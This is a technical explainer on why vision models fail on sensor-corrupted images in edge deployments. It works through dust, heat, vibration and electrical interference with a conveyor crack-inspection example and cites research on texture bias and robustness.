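# Out-of-distribution failure in vision systems and sensor-corrupted inputs in edge deployments

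## What the model was trained on and what the sensor delivers

A machine vision system joins a camera to a model, a program that takes in each picture as an array of numbers and returns an answer such as "sound" or "cracked". Most such models are neural networks, which learn from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect pictures, people label them, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. An out-of-distribution failure is a wrong answer that occurs because a picture differs from anything that collection process would have produced. The scene may be new, but in factories, vehicles and outdoor installations the scene is often ordinary and the picture differs because dust has settled on the lens, heat has made the sensor noisy, or a motor is shaking the mount. A change to the input that is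 caused by the sensor or its surroundings, and not intended to deceive, is called a corruption.

In an invented example with illustrative figures, a camera hangs over a conveyor belt in an unheated hall and takes 30 pictures a second. Two steel brackets pass under it each second, and about one in a hundred is cracked. A small computer bolted beside the camera runs a neural network that labels the brackets, and an air jet blows those labeled as cracked into a reject bin. Before installation, the developers tested the network on 20,000 pictures held out of training, and it labeled 99.5% of them correctly.

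### The condition behind a test score

That 99.5% holds only for pictures like the 20,000. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, express the condition with two averages:

$$R_{emp}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(f(x_i),y_i) \qquad R_{true}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

*f* is the network, *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct answer and *L* is a penalty, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *R_emp* is the error rate on the *n* pictures, and *R_true* is the error rate over everything the camera might deliver in use, which follows an unknown distribution *p*. As *n* grows, *R_emp* approaches *R_true* if the *n* pictures come from *p*. With 20,000 pictures, chance shifts *R_emp* by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. More pictures from the same clean camera would reduce that shift but would not help estimate the error rate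 with a dirty camera.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Two kinds of shift matter here, and they call for different responses.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given scene stays the same. In symbols, *p(x)* changes and *p(y|x)*, the probability of each answer given the input, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned from daytime pictures and then runs at night. It also lists causes such as cameras that start to produce blurred images and sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate more. On the conveyor, a dusty lens causes covariate shift because it changes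 the picture of a cracked bracket but not the right answer, which is still "cracked".

Semantic shift occurs when the input shows something outside the classes the model was trained on. If a glove falls on the belt, the network will still assign it to one of its two classes, both of which are wrong. Papers define the term differently. Tamang and colleagues use it for any change in *p(y|x)*, and Hodge and colleagues include changes in what a label means. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the narrower sense, which covers only new categories, and treats semantic and covariate shift as separate axes. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a model with no bicycle class, while familiar objects seen at night are a covariate shift. Both can occur at once, as when the glove arrives under the dusty lens.

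### From light to an array of numbers

Light from the bracket passes through the protective cover and the lens, which focuses it. Dust, smoke or water can block or scatter it there. The light then falls on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells (pixels) that collect charge during the exposure, which lasts a fraction of a second. Vibration during the exposure blurs the image, and heat adds charge that did not come from light. The readout electronics then measure the charges and pass them on as numbers. Electrical interference can add false signal here, and a readout fault can wipe out a whole row or column of pixels.

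*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz et al., 2025) catalogues camera faults along this same path for a spacecraft designed to hop around on a comet. The spacecraft's dust comes from thrusters and its radiation exposure is far worse than in a factory hall, but the components are familiar.

What leaves the readout is still no colour picture. In the usual design each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour. The image signal processor (ISP), a circuit or piece of software, turns these raw readings into a finished image. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, describe the conventional sequence:

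1. Subtract the black level, the reading a pixel gives in darkness.
2. Replace known bad pixels, typically with values interpolated from their neighbours.
3. Fill in the two missing colours at every pixel (demosaicing).
4. Reduce noise.
5. Scale the colour channels so that neutral surfaces look neutral (white balance), then correct the remaining colour errors.
6. Compress the brightness range and apply a gamma curve, which suits the values to human eyes and ordinary displays.
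7. Sharpen, then compress the file, often as a JPEG.

The network gets the result of all this. It never receives the light, or even the raw readings.

The ISP can enlarge a fault because demosaicing mixes a defective pixel's value into its neighbours. *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025), a review of how cameras age, cites a finding that two defects within a 5×5 block can affect up to 256 pixels, a 16×16 block, after demosaicing and JPEG compression.

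Processing inside the camera can hide sensor defects. Two of the eight cameras that Jöchl and Uhl measured showed no growth in defects at a high sensitivity setting (ISO 3200), most likely because the cameras suppressed them automatically. A finished image can therefore look clean while the sensor deteriorates, with interpolated estimates in place of the defective pixels' values.

The choice of image processing can change a network's answers even when nothing is faulty. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) had five phones photograph the same pictures on a screen in a darkened room, then ran one fixed network on the photos. Accuracy was similar across the phones, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the pictures at least one phone's photo led to a right answer and at least one other's to a wrong one. They then converted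 the same raw photos with ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins for two image signal processors, and 14% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Changing only the compression format flipped nearly 10%. In one case, a phone that nobody touched took two photos about a second apart, and the network labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

These percentages come from 2020 phones and a small network, so they will not carry over to a current system, but the mechanism will. Training images also came through a particular chain of lens, sensor and ISP, so a firmware update that changes the sharpening causes a covariate shift even when the lens is clean.

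### What is different about an edge device

An edge device is a computer at or near the sensor that runs the model locally, with limited memory, power and cooling. *DIALER* (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for running models locally: privacy law favours keeping video on site, a single 4K security camera can generate up to 56 megabits a second, and answers are needed within milliseconds. On the conveyor, a new picture arrives every 33 milliseconds.

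If the pictures never leave the device, nobody looks at them and notices that something is wrong. Nobody labels them either, so the error rate in the field is unknown. One remedy is to have a much larger "teacher" model label a sample of recent pictures, then retrain the small model on those labels. Ryu and colleagues put the computing needed for this whole procedure at 3.3 to 9 times that of the model's ordinary work, which is impractical on very small hardware. *Legilimens* (2025) tested a method that selects from a store of ready-trained models, and found that keeping the selector up to date took 71% of the median computing time on a small mobile-class device. Corrupted inputs add a further difficulty, because the teacher has only the same corrupted pictures to work from.

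Small models have become much better at coping without retraining. Ryu and colleagues tested DINOv3-S, a 21-million-parameter network distilled from one with 7 billion, on four sets of driving footage. With its weights frozen, it averaged 88.8%, ahead of the systems that kept retraining. But it mistook 41% of trucks and 24% of buses for cars, which were far more common in the footage. A cracked bracket presents roughly the same problem as a truck in that data: it is rare, looks similar to a sound one, and is the case that matters most to get right.

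Then there is age. Cameras of the same model leave the factory nearly alike and drift apart. Pixel defects appear suddenly, at random places and times, and stay. Jöchl and Uhl give an empirical formula for how many arrive per year on each square millimetre of sensor:

$$D = A\,S^{B}\,\mathrm{ISO}^{C}$$

*S* is the pixel width in micrometres and ISO is the sensitivity setting. For the CMOS-type sensors in most current cameras, *A* is about 0.105, *B* is −3.03 and *C* is 0.506. Suppose the conveyor camera has 3-micrometre pixels, a sensor of 35 square millimetres and a setting of ISO 400. The formula gives about three new defects a year, or about nine with 2-micrometre pixels. These figures are rough, since Jöchl and Uhl's measurements agreed with the formula only partly. Three bad pixels among millions will rarely change the model's answer. Dust is probably a greater worry, because it builds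 up until somebody cleans it off, and a camera nearer the grinding machine may collect more of it.

The parts being inspected also change. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) describes a system that inspects one product over a long period while temperature, humidity, lighting, tool wear and new batches of material alter how the product looks, too gradually to date the shift to a single day.

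*SPARC* (2026) reports that PatchCore, a method for locating defects, scores 92.7% for outlining them on the inspection benchmark MVTec AD but 53.8% on its successor, MVTec AD 2, which adds lighting absent from training. Harder objects and subtler defects may explain much of that gap, but controlled comparisons within MVTec AD 2 still show substantial losses from lighting alone.

### No image, a bad image, and a silent failure

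The easiest fault to handle in a conveyor camera is a missing image. If a cable comes loose, for example, the next frame does not arrive and a timer stops the belt. A visibly bad image, such as a black frame or one with a grey band across half of it, is almost as easy to handle because a few lines of code can usually detect it.

The hard case is a silent failure, in which an image looks usable but the model gives a wrong answer with normal confidence and no warning. A classifier normally assigns a probability to each class, and its confidence is the largest of these. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that deployed vision systems commonly accept an answer automatically when its confidence exceeds a threshold, so they also accept confident errors.

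A confidence threshold can catch some sensor errors. In the phone experiment, it would have caught many of the pictures whose answers flipped, since most had low confidence to begin with. But it would be unwise to count on this. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) compared nine ways of scoring confidence on four medical and biological imaging tasks, with noise, blur, brightness changes and distortion among the shifts, and found that none reliably prevented silent failures. Its main measure is roughly the error rate among the images still accepted, averaged over increasingly strict confidence thresholds. For plain confidence, corruption raised this from 6.7% to 8.2% on lung scans and from 13.3% to 55.6% on microscope images of cells. In one of the paper's examples, brightening a photograph of a malignant skin lesion made it look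 smoother and paler, like a benign one.

Corruption can also destroy visual information. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) took 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures on a screen while varying the room light and camera settings. Some of the photographs had lost the visual features that any model would need. Later processing cannot recover these features, because the sensor's electrical signal limits the information available to it.

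Overexposure can erase a defect from an image. Suppose the pixels along a crack read 140 and those of the metal around it read 170, on a scale that stops at 255. If the light doubles, they should read 280 and 340, but both read 255. The crack is no longer in the data, so a better network would not find it either.

Strictly speaking, this case is no longer covariate shift. The right answer for the bracket is unchanged, but *p(y|x)* for the pixels has changed because cracked and sound brackets now produce the same picture. Since 99 brackets in 100 are sound, the best guess from such a picture is "sound", with 99% confidence. That confidence would be calibrated, but the system would miss every crack. The only useful response is to withhold an answer and get a better picture.

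### What a wrong answer costs on the conveyor

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), which draws on industrial experience with visual inspection, reports that in production a defective part misclassified as good costs significantly more than a false alarm. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a cracked bracket that reaches a customer costs €50, while rejecting a sound one costs €1 because a worker has to check it again. Suppose also that a film of dust blurs the image and makes fine cracks fainter.

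| Per hour: 7,200 brackets, 72 of them cracked | Clean lens | Dusty lens |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cracks | 1.4 (2%) | 28.8 (40%) |
| Sound brackets in the reject bin | 35.6 (0.5%) | 14.3 (0.2%) |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Cost of errors | €108 | €1,454 |

Accuracy falls by only a tenth of a point, but the cost rises more than thirteenfold. The reject bin receives about 58 brackets an hour, down from about 106, which looks like an improvement in the brackets to a casual observer.

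## How heat, dust, vibration and electrical interference change an image

Four common causes of corrupted images on a working machine are heat, vibration, electrical interference and dust, such as the film on the conveyor camera. They act at different points between the camera bracket and the finished image, so they change the image in different ways. A hairline crack stays much more visible under some of these changes than others.

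### Heat: grain, hot pixels and a drifting focus

Heat frees electrons in a pixel's silicon just as light does, and the pixel stores both kinds together. The heat-generated flow is called dark current because it continues with the lens cap on. *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors* (2014), a tutorial, traces it largely to imperfections in the silicon and at its surface. Engineers commonly assume that it doubles every 7 °C:

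$$D(T)=D_0\cdot 2^{(T-T_0)/7}$$

*D₀* is the dark current at a reference temperature *T₀*, usually measured in electrons per pixel per second. Warming the sensor from 25 to 60 °C doubles the dark current five times, a 32-fold increase.

On average, the extra charge only makes black a little brighter, and the image signal processor can subtract that offset but not the random variation around it. A pixel that collects *N* electrons on average varies from frame to frame by about √*N*, which is called shot noise. With 32 times the dark current, the shot noise from that current is √32, or about 5.7, times as large. It appears as grain, most visibly in the shadows, where there is little real signal to hide it.

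The 7 °C figure is only a rule of thumb. In *TEQUILA* (2026), Watson and Globus describe an astronomical instrument built around a commercial Sony sensor. They found that cooling the sensor from −10 to −20 °C cut the dark current of its leakiest pixels by a factor of about 2.7, as the rule predicts. But dark current doubled every 5.2 °C in the sensor in *Characterization of the Teledyne COSMOS Camera* (2025) and every 8.3 °C in the one in *Multispectral CCD-in-CMOS Time Delay Integration imager for high resolution Earth observation* (2021). At those rates, a 35 °C rise would increase dark current 106-fold in the first sensor and 19-fold in the second.

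The physics behind the rule is an exponential law:

$$D \propto e^{-E_a/kT}$$

*T* is in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *Eₐ* is the activation energy, roughly the energy it takes to free an electron. It was about 0.6 electronvolts for the detectors in *Curving X-ray detectors for astrophysics applications* (2026). In the photon-counting sensor of *A megapixel time-gated SPAD image sensor for 2D and 3D imaging applications* (2019), about 80% of the pixels had an activation energy of 1.1 electronvolts above 30 °C, and the leakier ones fell between 0.55 and 1.1. Between 25 and 60 °C, an activation energy of 0.6 gives a 12-fold rise, and 1.1 gives a 90-fold rise. Covering the lens and measuring at two temperatures gives the actual figure for a particular sensor.

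Some dark signal remains even when the sensor is cold. In the camera tested for *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (2025), a faint glow from the sensor's amplifiers was stronger than thermal dark current below 0 °C, and the glow hardly changed with temperature.

Whether a 32-fold rise matters depends on the starting level. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (Lizzana, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reports leakage of 35 electrons a second at 35 °C. By the 7 °C rule, that becomes about 420 a second at 60 °C. A 10-millisecond exposure would then collect about four electrons, too few to notice against the sensor's readout noise of 12 electrons. The Earth-observation imager leaks 10,200 electrons a second at room temperature. Using its own doubling step, it would collect about 1,900 electrons in the same exposure at 60 °C, with shot noise of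 about 44 electrons, enough to spoil a dim picture.

Some pixels leak far more current than their neighbours and appear as bright dots, called hot pixels. Forcina and Carbone (2018), in *Modelling dark current and hot pixels in imaging sensors*, took pictures in complete darkness with an astronomical camera at −10, 0 and 10 °C. Their statistical model classified about 1.2% of the pixels as moderately hot and 0.2% as very hot, and no simple formula in temperature and exposure time fitted the results. Their exposures lasted up to ten minutes, so most of these pixels would not be noticeable at video frame rates. In Watson and Globus's sensor, warming from −20 °C to −10 °C raised the share of pixels above a fixed leakage threshold from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 430. These pixels fade again as the sensor cools, unlike the permanent defects that Jöchl and Uhl counted.

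Since each pixel leaks at its own rate, part of the grain, called fixed-pattern noise, stays in the same place from frame to frame. Fixed-pattern noise also includes stripes. Lizzana and colleagues found that their sensor produced column-shaped stripes even in exposures too short to collect dark current, because each column has its own converters. Software can remove a fixed pattern by subtracting a dark frame, a picture taken with the lens covered, but only if the dark frame was taken at the same temperature and exposure time as the image.

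Matthews, Sorell and Falkner (2018), in *Determining Image Sensor Temperature Using Dark Current*, showed how closely the dark-current pattern follows temperature. They recorded dark frames from three Raspberry Pi camera sensors at 5-degree steps from 10 to 50 °C, then compared them with pictures of an evenly lit surface taken at about 30 °C. The match improved as the dark-frame temperature rose, then levelled off near the temperature of the pictures. This gave temperature estimates between 28 and 31 °C, with an error of up to 4.5 degrees. Because the pattern changes with temperature, a dark frame recorded in January will not properly cancel it in July.

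#### When the network heats the sensor

Much of the heat comes from the camera itself. Lizzana and colleagues ran a sensor in a laboratory at about 20 °C, and its temperature settled at 35 °C after an hour of streaming. Its dark frames were uneven, probably because electronics at the sides warmed some areas of the sensor more than others.

Running the neural network right next to the sensor adds to the heat. In *Stagioni*, Kodukula, Katrawala and colleagues (2020) studied chips that stack the image sensor, the memory and the network's processor in one package. Moving pixels between separate chips takes a lot of energy, and in their model stacking cut the power of one vision system from 2.7 to 1.3 watts. No programmable chip of this kind was on sale, so they simulated the heat flow. To check the simulation, they applied it to an ordinary phone-class camera, where it predicted 34.8 °C and they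 measured 35.0 °C. With a 1-watt processor underneath, the simulated sensor settled at about 61 °C.

Researchers measured noise on real hardware by warming a 3-megapixel sensor with a heat gun in a dark room. The sensor's built-in noise correction worked up to a certain temperature, above which noise rose steeply. That threshold was lower, at around 52 °C, with the long exposures and high amplification used in dim light. Heat also affected daylight pictures, and the one taken at the higher temperature was brighter overall and grainier.

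Part of this heat dissipates almost at once. When the simulated processor's power dropped from 2.5 watts to 0.1, the sensor cooled by 13 °C within 20 milliseconds, although the package around it takes tens of seconds to reach a stable temperature. Kodukula and colleagues therefore proposed pausing the network for a single frame to take a clean picture. In simulation, a 33-millisecond pause cooled the sensor from 87 to 74 °C. Pausing leaves some frames unprocessed, which can be avoided by temporarily moving the work to a second processor further from the sensor.

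On the conveyor, the computer sits beside the camera rather than under the sensor. That should help keep the sensor cool, since Kodukula and colleagues saw no rise in a phone's camera temperature when they loaded the processor, which was on a separate board. But if the computer and camera share a sealed dustproof box, they will warm the same air.

#### Focus

Heat also moves the focus. The lens barrel expands and the lens elements bend light slightly differently, so the sharp image forms a small distance *Δz* in front of the sensor or behind it. A point of light then becomes a disc of diameter

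$$b=\frac{\Delta z}{N}$$

where *N* is the f-number, the focal length divided by the diameter of the lens opening (the aperture). As an illustration, a shift of 20 micrometres at f/2.8 gives a disc of 7 micrometres, more than two pixels wide if the pixels measure 3 micrometres. Fine detail fades and the picture has no extra grain to give the problem away. Cold has the same effect, so a lens focused in August may be soft in January.

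Narrowing the aperture to f/5.6 would halve the disc's diameter but admit only a quarter of the light, so the exposure would have to be four times as long.

### Vibration: smear and bent edges

A longer exposure is a problem if the camera is shaking. Suppose it rocks back and forth with angle *A* sin(2π*fτ*) at time *τ*, where *f* is the number of swings per second and *A* is the largest tilt in radians. A small tilt shifts the picture by that angle times *F*, the focal length measured in pixels. Between the start and end of an exposure of length *t*, the picture therefore moves by

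$$AF\left[\sin 2\pi f(\tau+t)-\sin 2\pi f\tau\right]=2AF\cos(2\pi f\tau+\pi ft)\,\sin(\pi ft)$$

The cosine depends on when in the swing the exposure happens, and it is never more than 1. So for exposures up to half a swing,

$$\text{smear}\le 2AF\sin(\pi ft)$$

If a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels swings 0.05° (0.00087 radians) each way 50 times a second, a 2-millisecond exposure smears the picture by up to 0.8 pixels, and a 10-millisecond exposure by up to 2.6. Exposures longer than 10 milliseconds do not increase the worst case, because the camera moves from one extreme to the other in that time. Dim light makes the blur worse because the camera lengthens its exposures to compensate.

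A smear of 2.6 pixels is small compared with a bracket but can obscure a hairline crack. If a crack is one pixel wide and 30 grey levels darker than the metal, smearing it across its width makes it wider and only about 12 levels darker than the metal, while smearing it along its length hardly changes it. The same vibration can therefore hide cracks that run in one direction and leave others clear.

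The blur also differs between neighbouring frames. A 2-millisecond exposure smears the image by 0.8 pixels in the middle of the swing, where the camera moves fastest, but by less than 0.1 pixels at the turning point. A person who checks only one saved frame may well pick a sharp one and miss the blur.

Many sensors add a second distortion. With a rolling shutter, the rows start and finish their exposures one after another from top to bottom, so the lower rows show a slightly later moment. If an object moves sideways at *v* pixels a second and the sensor takes *T* seconds to get from the first row to the last, a vertical edge leans by

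$$\text{lean}=v\,T$$

from the top of the picture to the bottom. At an illustrative 500 pixels a second and 20 milliseconds, that is 10 pixels. If every training picture came from a belt at that speed, the network learned from leaning brackets and the lean does no harm. Trouble starts when somebody changes the belt speed, which is a covariate shift with a perfectly healthy camera.

Vibration under a rolling shutter bends straight edges into waves because the camera's tilt changes between rows. In the example, a vibration of 50 cycles per second completes one full wave during the 20-millisecond readout and shifts rows by up to 1.3 pixels to either side. A shorter exposure sharpens each row but doesn't change the wave. A faster readout reduces the bending. Lizzana and colleagues' sensor can deliver 150 full frames a second, so it reads out each frame in at most about 7 milliseconds. A global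 shutter exposes all rows at the same moment, which removes the bending, but movement during the exposure still smears the image.

### Dust and water: lost light and added light

A grain of dust on the lens or its cover rarely looks like a grain in the picture. It is far out of focus, and each pixel gathers light through the whole lens opening, so the grain removes a little light from many pixels. Willson, Maimone and colleagues, in *An Optical Model for Image Artifacts Produced by Dust Particles on Lenses*, worked out the geometry at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for the cameras of two Mars rovers. For a grain of diameter *d* that is somewhat smaller than the opening, of diameter *c*, the size of the opening sets the size of the spot and the ratio of the areas sets its darkness:

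$$\text{fraction of light lost}=\left(\frac{d}{c}\right)^2$$

Researchers scattered test particles on a window in front of a 24-millimetre lens to check a model's predictions of dust-spot size. At f/22 the model predicted spots 98 pixels across, and the measured spots were 90 to 102 pixels. At f/11 it predicted 195 pixels, and the measured spots were 191 to 203. By the model's formula, a quarter-millimetre grain blocks about 5.5% of the light at f/22 and 1.4% at f/11. Narrowing the aperture to improve focus therefore makes dust spots smaller and darker.

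How much such faint spots matter depends on the target's contrast. Engineers expected contrast as low as 0.5% at some proposed Mars landing sites, where the lander had to estimate its sideways speed by matching pictures of the ground. A fixed spot several per cent dark could be the strongest feature in view, which would make the lander appear to stand still. In simulations, the software still worked with one or two grains on the camera. The rovers' distance-measuring software lost at most 3% of its readings with up to 2,000 simulated grains of 45 micrometres or less, and both rovers later drove with dusty cameras without noticeable loss. These results may not carry over to a plain classifier, because the rovers' software discarded matches that failed its consistency checks, while a plain classifier has no such step and gives an answer for every image.

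A film of dust is a different problem because of the light it adds. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, describe a dirty lens with one equation:

$$I=I_0\cdot a+c\cdot b$$

*I₀* is the clean picture and *I* is the dirty one. At each pixel, *a* is the fraction of light that gets through the dirt, and *b* is how strongly the dirt scatters stray light into the camera. The number *c*, which earlier meant the lens opening, is now the total light falling on the lens from outside. A test of the equation projected a shifting checkerboard onto a scene. The black squares sent out no light, so any brightness there was scatter. Once separated, the scatter and the transmitted light added up to the fully lit picture with an average error of 0.6%.

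In the conveyor example, a crack reads 140 and the metal next to it reads 170, on a scale proportional to light. If a film lets through 80% of the light and adds 60 everywhere, the readings become 172 and 196, and the gap shrinks from 30 to 24. The camera then shortens the exposure to correct the extra brightness, which reduces the gap to about 20. Average brightness returns to normal, but the crack has lost about a third of its contrast. Software can stretch the contrast again if *a*, *b* and *c* are known, but this also amplifies the shot noise from the scattered light.

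Because *c* includes all the light that reaches the lens, the source can be outside the picture. Low sun through an open door could wash out the brackets even if the belt is no brighter. When a bright source is in view, dust and scratches spread its light into haze and radiating streaks, as *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (2020) describes. Clean lenses also scatter some light, and dirt adds to it. *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007) measured how bright objects lower contrast across a whole picture through repeated scattering inside the camera.

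Where any light gets through, fine detail survives but is fainter, because the dirt is too blurred to create or erase sharp edges. *Let's See Clearly* (2021), which trains a network to remove dirt marks from video, relies on this. Where *a* is zero, as when a thick splash of mud covers the whole opening through which light reaches those pixels, no detail can be recovered. Muddy water generally both blocks and scatters light, according to *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (Li and Cao, 2025).

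A drop of clear water on the glass acts as a small extra lens. It bends in light from another part of the scene, so the pixels behind it show displaced or smeared content, which a map of brightness losses cannot represent. Condensation is closer to dust in its effect, because many tiny droplets scatter light and turn the picture milky. It forms when damp air meets cold glass, for instance when a door opens and warm air reaches a camera left overnight in an unheated hall.

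### Electrical interference: wrong values and missing rows

Cables and circuit tracks pick up electromagnetic waves, which could come from a motor drive or a welder near the conveyor. The effect on the image depends on whether the interference enters before or after the sensor digitizes its measurements.

After that conversion, each value travels as ones and zeros, which the receiver tells apart by comparing a voltage with a threshold. A strong disturbance can push a one below the threshold or a zero above it. If the error goes undetected, the pixel value will be wrong, often by a large amount. Many cameras detect such errors with a checksum, a number calculated from the data and sent along with it, but the way they handle a detected error can alter the image more visibly than the error itself. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection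 Attacks on Object Detection*, explain that many off-the-shelf sensors discard the whole damaged row and move the following rows up to fill the gap.

This disrupts the colours. In the usual filter pattern, one row alternates red and green and the next alternates green and blue:

| Row | Filters the software expects | Readings it gets after one lost row |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | red, green, red, green | green, blue, green, blue |
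| Even | green, blue, green, blue | red, green, red, green |

Below the gap, the software treats green readings as red and blue, and red and blue readings as green. Suppose grey metal gives raw readings of 60 in red, 100 in green and 70 in blue. White balance normally multiplies red by 1.67 and blue by 1.43, which brings all three to 100, so the metal looks grey. After the shift, the same multipliers give 167 for red and 143 for blue, while green drops to about 65, so the metal looks purple. A second lost row realigns the pattern, so the purple area ends there and forms a strip. Further lost rows make more strips if they are not adjacent.

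A monochrome camera has no colour pattern to disrupt, so it would not have this problem. A lost row would still shift the rest of the picture by one pixel.

The strips can make a network much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues took 94 pairs of street photographs, with and without interference, and tested three object detectors on them after training the detectors further on the undisturbed photographs. On a standard score for finding and locating objects, YOLOv8 fell from 68.0% without interference to 31.1% with it, and it reported trucks where there was only discoloured road. Co-DETR, a larger and slower type of network, fell only from 90.3% to 88.4%. Both scores without interference are probably too high, because the extra training used those same photographs. Without that training, the two networks lost similar amounts (5.9 and 4.8 points), so the choice of network is unlikely to explain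 the whole difference.

If interference enters before the analog-to-digital conversion, a checksum can't detect it, because the sensor correctly transmits a measurement that was already wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced translucent red, green and blue bands this way, with the scene still visible behind them and no rows lost. All six detectors they tested performed worse. One of them, YOLOv8n, found 55.5% of the objects instead of 75.0%, but the share of its detections that were correct rose from 73.6% to 81.0%, so anyone counting only false alarms would have seen an improvement.

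Both experiments used deliberate interference strong enough to visibly affect the image. They show what interference can do to an image, but don't establish how often ordinary factory machinery causes it. Milder effects can also come from the sensor itself. Watson and Globus measured faint horizontal stripes, about a third of an electron in strength, with no outside source of interference.

### Combinations, and how fast each cause changes

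These causes rarely act separately, mostly because the camera's response to one worsens the effect of another. Suppose mud blocks half the light and scatters little back in. Automatic exposure doubles the exposure time from 4 to 8 milliseconds. With the shake from the earlier example, the worst smear rises from 1.5 to 2.5 pixels, and the sensor collects twice the dark charge. The image has normal brightness and its most obvious fault is motion blur, but the vibration has not changed, and wiping off the mud would remove the added blur. If the exposure time cannot increase further, the camera amplifies the signal instead, which lowers the temperature at which heat noise becomes a problem. A network that passed separate tests for dirt, blur and noise may never have processed an image with all three.

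The causes also work at very different speeds:

| Cause | How fast the picture changes | What stays in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | Within milliseconds, and between neighbouring frames | Nothing |
| Electrical interference | Within a single frame, often in bursts | Usually nothing |
| Heat from a processor under the sensor | About 20 milliseconds for the first drop or rise, then tens of seconds | Hot pixels |
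| Camera warming up | About an hour | Hot pixels, column stripes |
| Weather and season | Hours to months | Hot pixels, column stripes |
| Water and condensation | Seconds to hours | Drops, until they run or dry |
| Dust | One event, or a build-up over weeks and months | Spots and haze |
| Ageing pixels | Each defect appears suddenly, a few each year | The defect, permanently |

Dust can change an image within a day or over many weeks. Willson and colleagues show pictures from the rover Spirit on two consecutive Martian days, clean on the first and speckled on the second, after the rover ground a rock in front of the camera. *Characterisation of deposited dust particles on Mars insight lander Instrument Context Camera* describes marked changes in the dust on the InSight lander's lens over the first 70 Martian days.

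How quickly a fault changes the image determines what a check has to compare. Vibration and interference show up as differences between neighbouring frames. The check has to look at every frame to catch them, because a sample taken once a minute will probably miss a burst. Dust and hot pixels stay in the same place while the brackets move past, so averaging a few thousand frames blurs out the brackets and leaves the marks. Heat is easiest to track with a thermometer, or with covered pixels at the sensor's edge if the camera includes them in its output. Watson and Globus found no covered pixels in their camera's images.

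Detecting a slow build-up of dust on the lens requires a reference image from the day of installation. A check that compares each day's images only with the previous day's could miss the build-up for months while the cracks become fainter in the images.

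## Why a network fails on images people can still read

A person can recognize a bracket in a picture despite considerable grain, blur or haze, but a neural network often cannot. Researchers have several explanations, some of which rest on controlled experiments. Others began as correlations, and at least one popular correlation did not hold up in a direct test.

Most explanations concern convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type on small devices. A CNN slides small grids of numbers, called filters, over the picture. Each grid is perhaps 3×3. At every position, the network multiplies each number in the filter by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. One filter's sums over the whole picture form a channel, and the next layer's filters work on those channels. Between layers, a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score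 per class.

### Texture, local shape and fine detail

The best-known explanation is that CNNs rely on texture more than on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed the pictures to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose the texture 77.9% of the time.

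Reliance on surface texture seemed to explain many of these failures, since noise breaks up a surface pattern long before it hides an outline. Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The share of its answers based on shape rose from 22% to 81%, and it handled almost every distortion they tried better than the ordinary network did. The exception was blur, on which it did worse. They suspected that the paintings contained too much fine detail and had taught the network to depend on sharp edges.

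Networks with a stronger preference for shape also resisted corruption better. But repainting also makes the training pictures far more varied, which might have helped on its own. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of shape from that of variety by training on edge maps, which are essentially line drawings without surface texture. They used a smaller ResNet and 20 ImageNet classes.

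| Training pictures | Shape answers on 100 conflicting pictures | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 64.7% |
| Photographs and edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Photographs and repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Photographs, and photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 79.0% |

The edge maps quadrupled the number of answers based on shape but did not improve accuracy on corrupted pictures. The most accurate network had only a modest preference for shape. Shape preference therefore only correlates with robustness, and the variety of the training pictures is the more likely cause.

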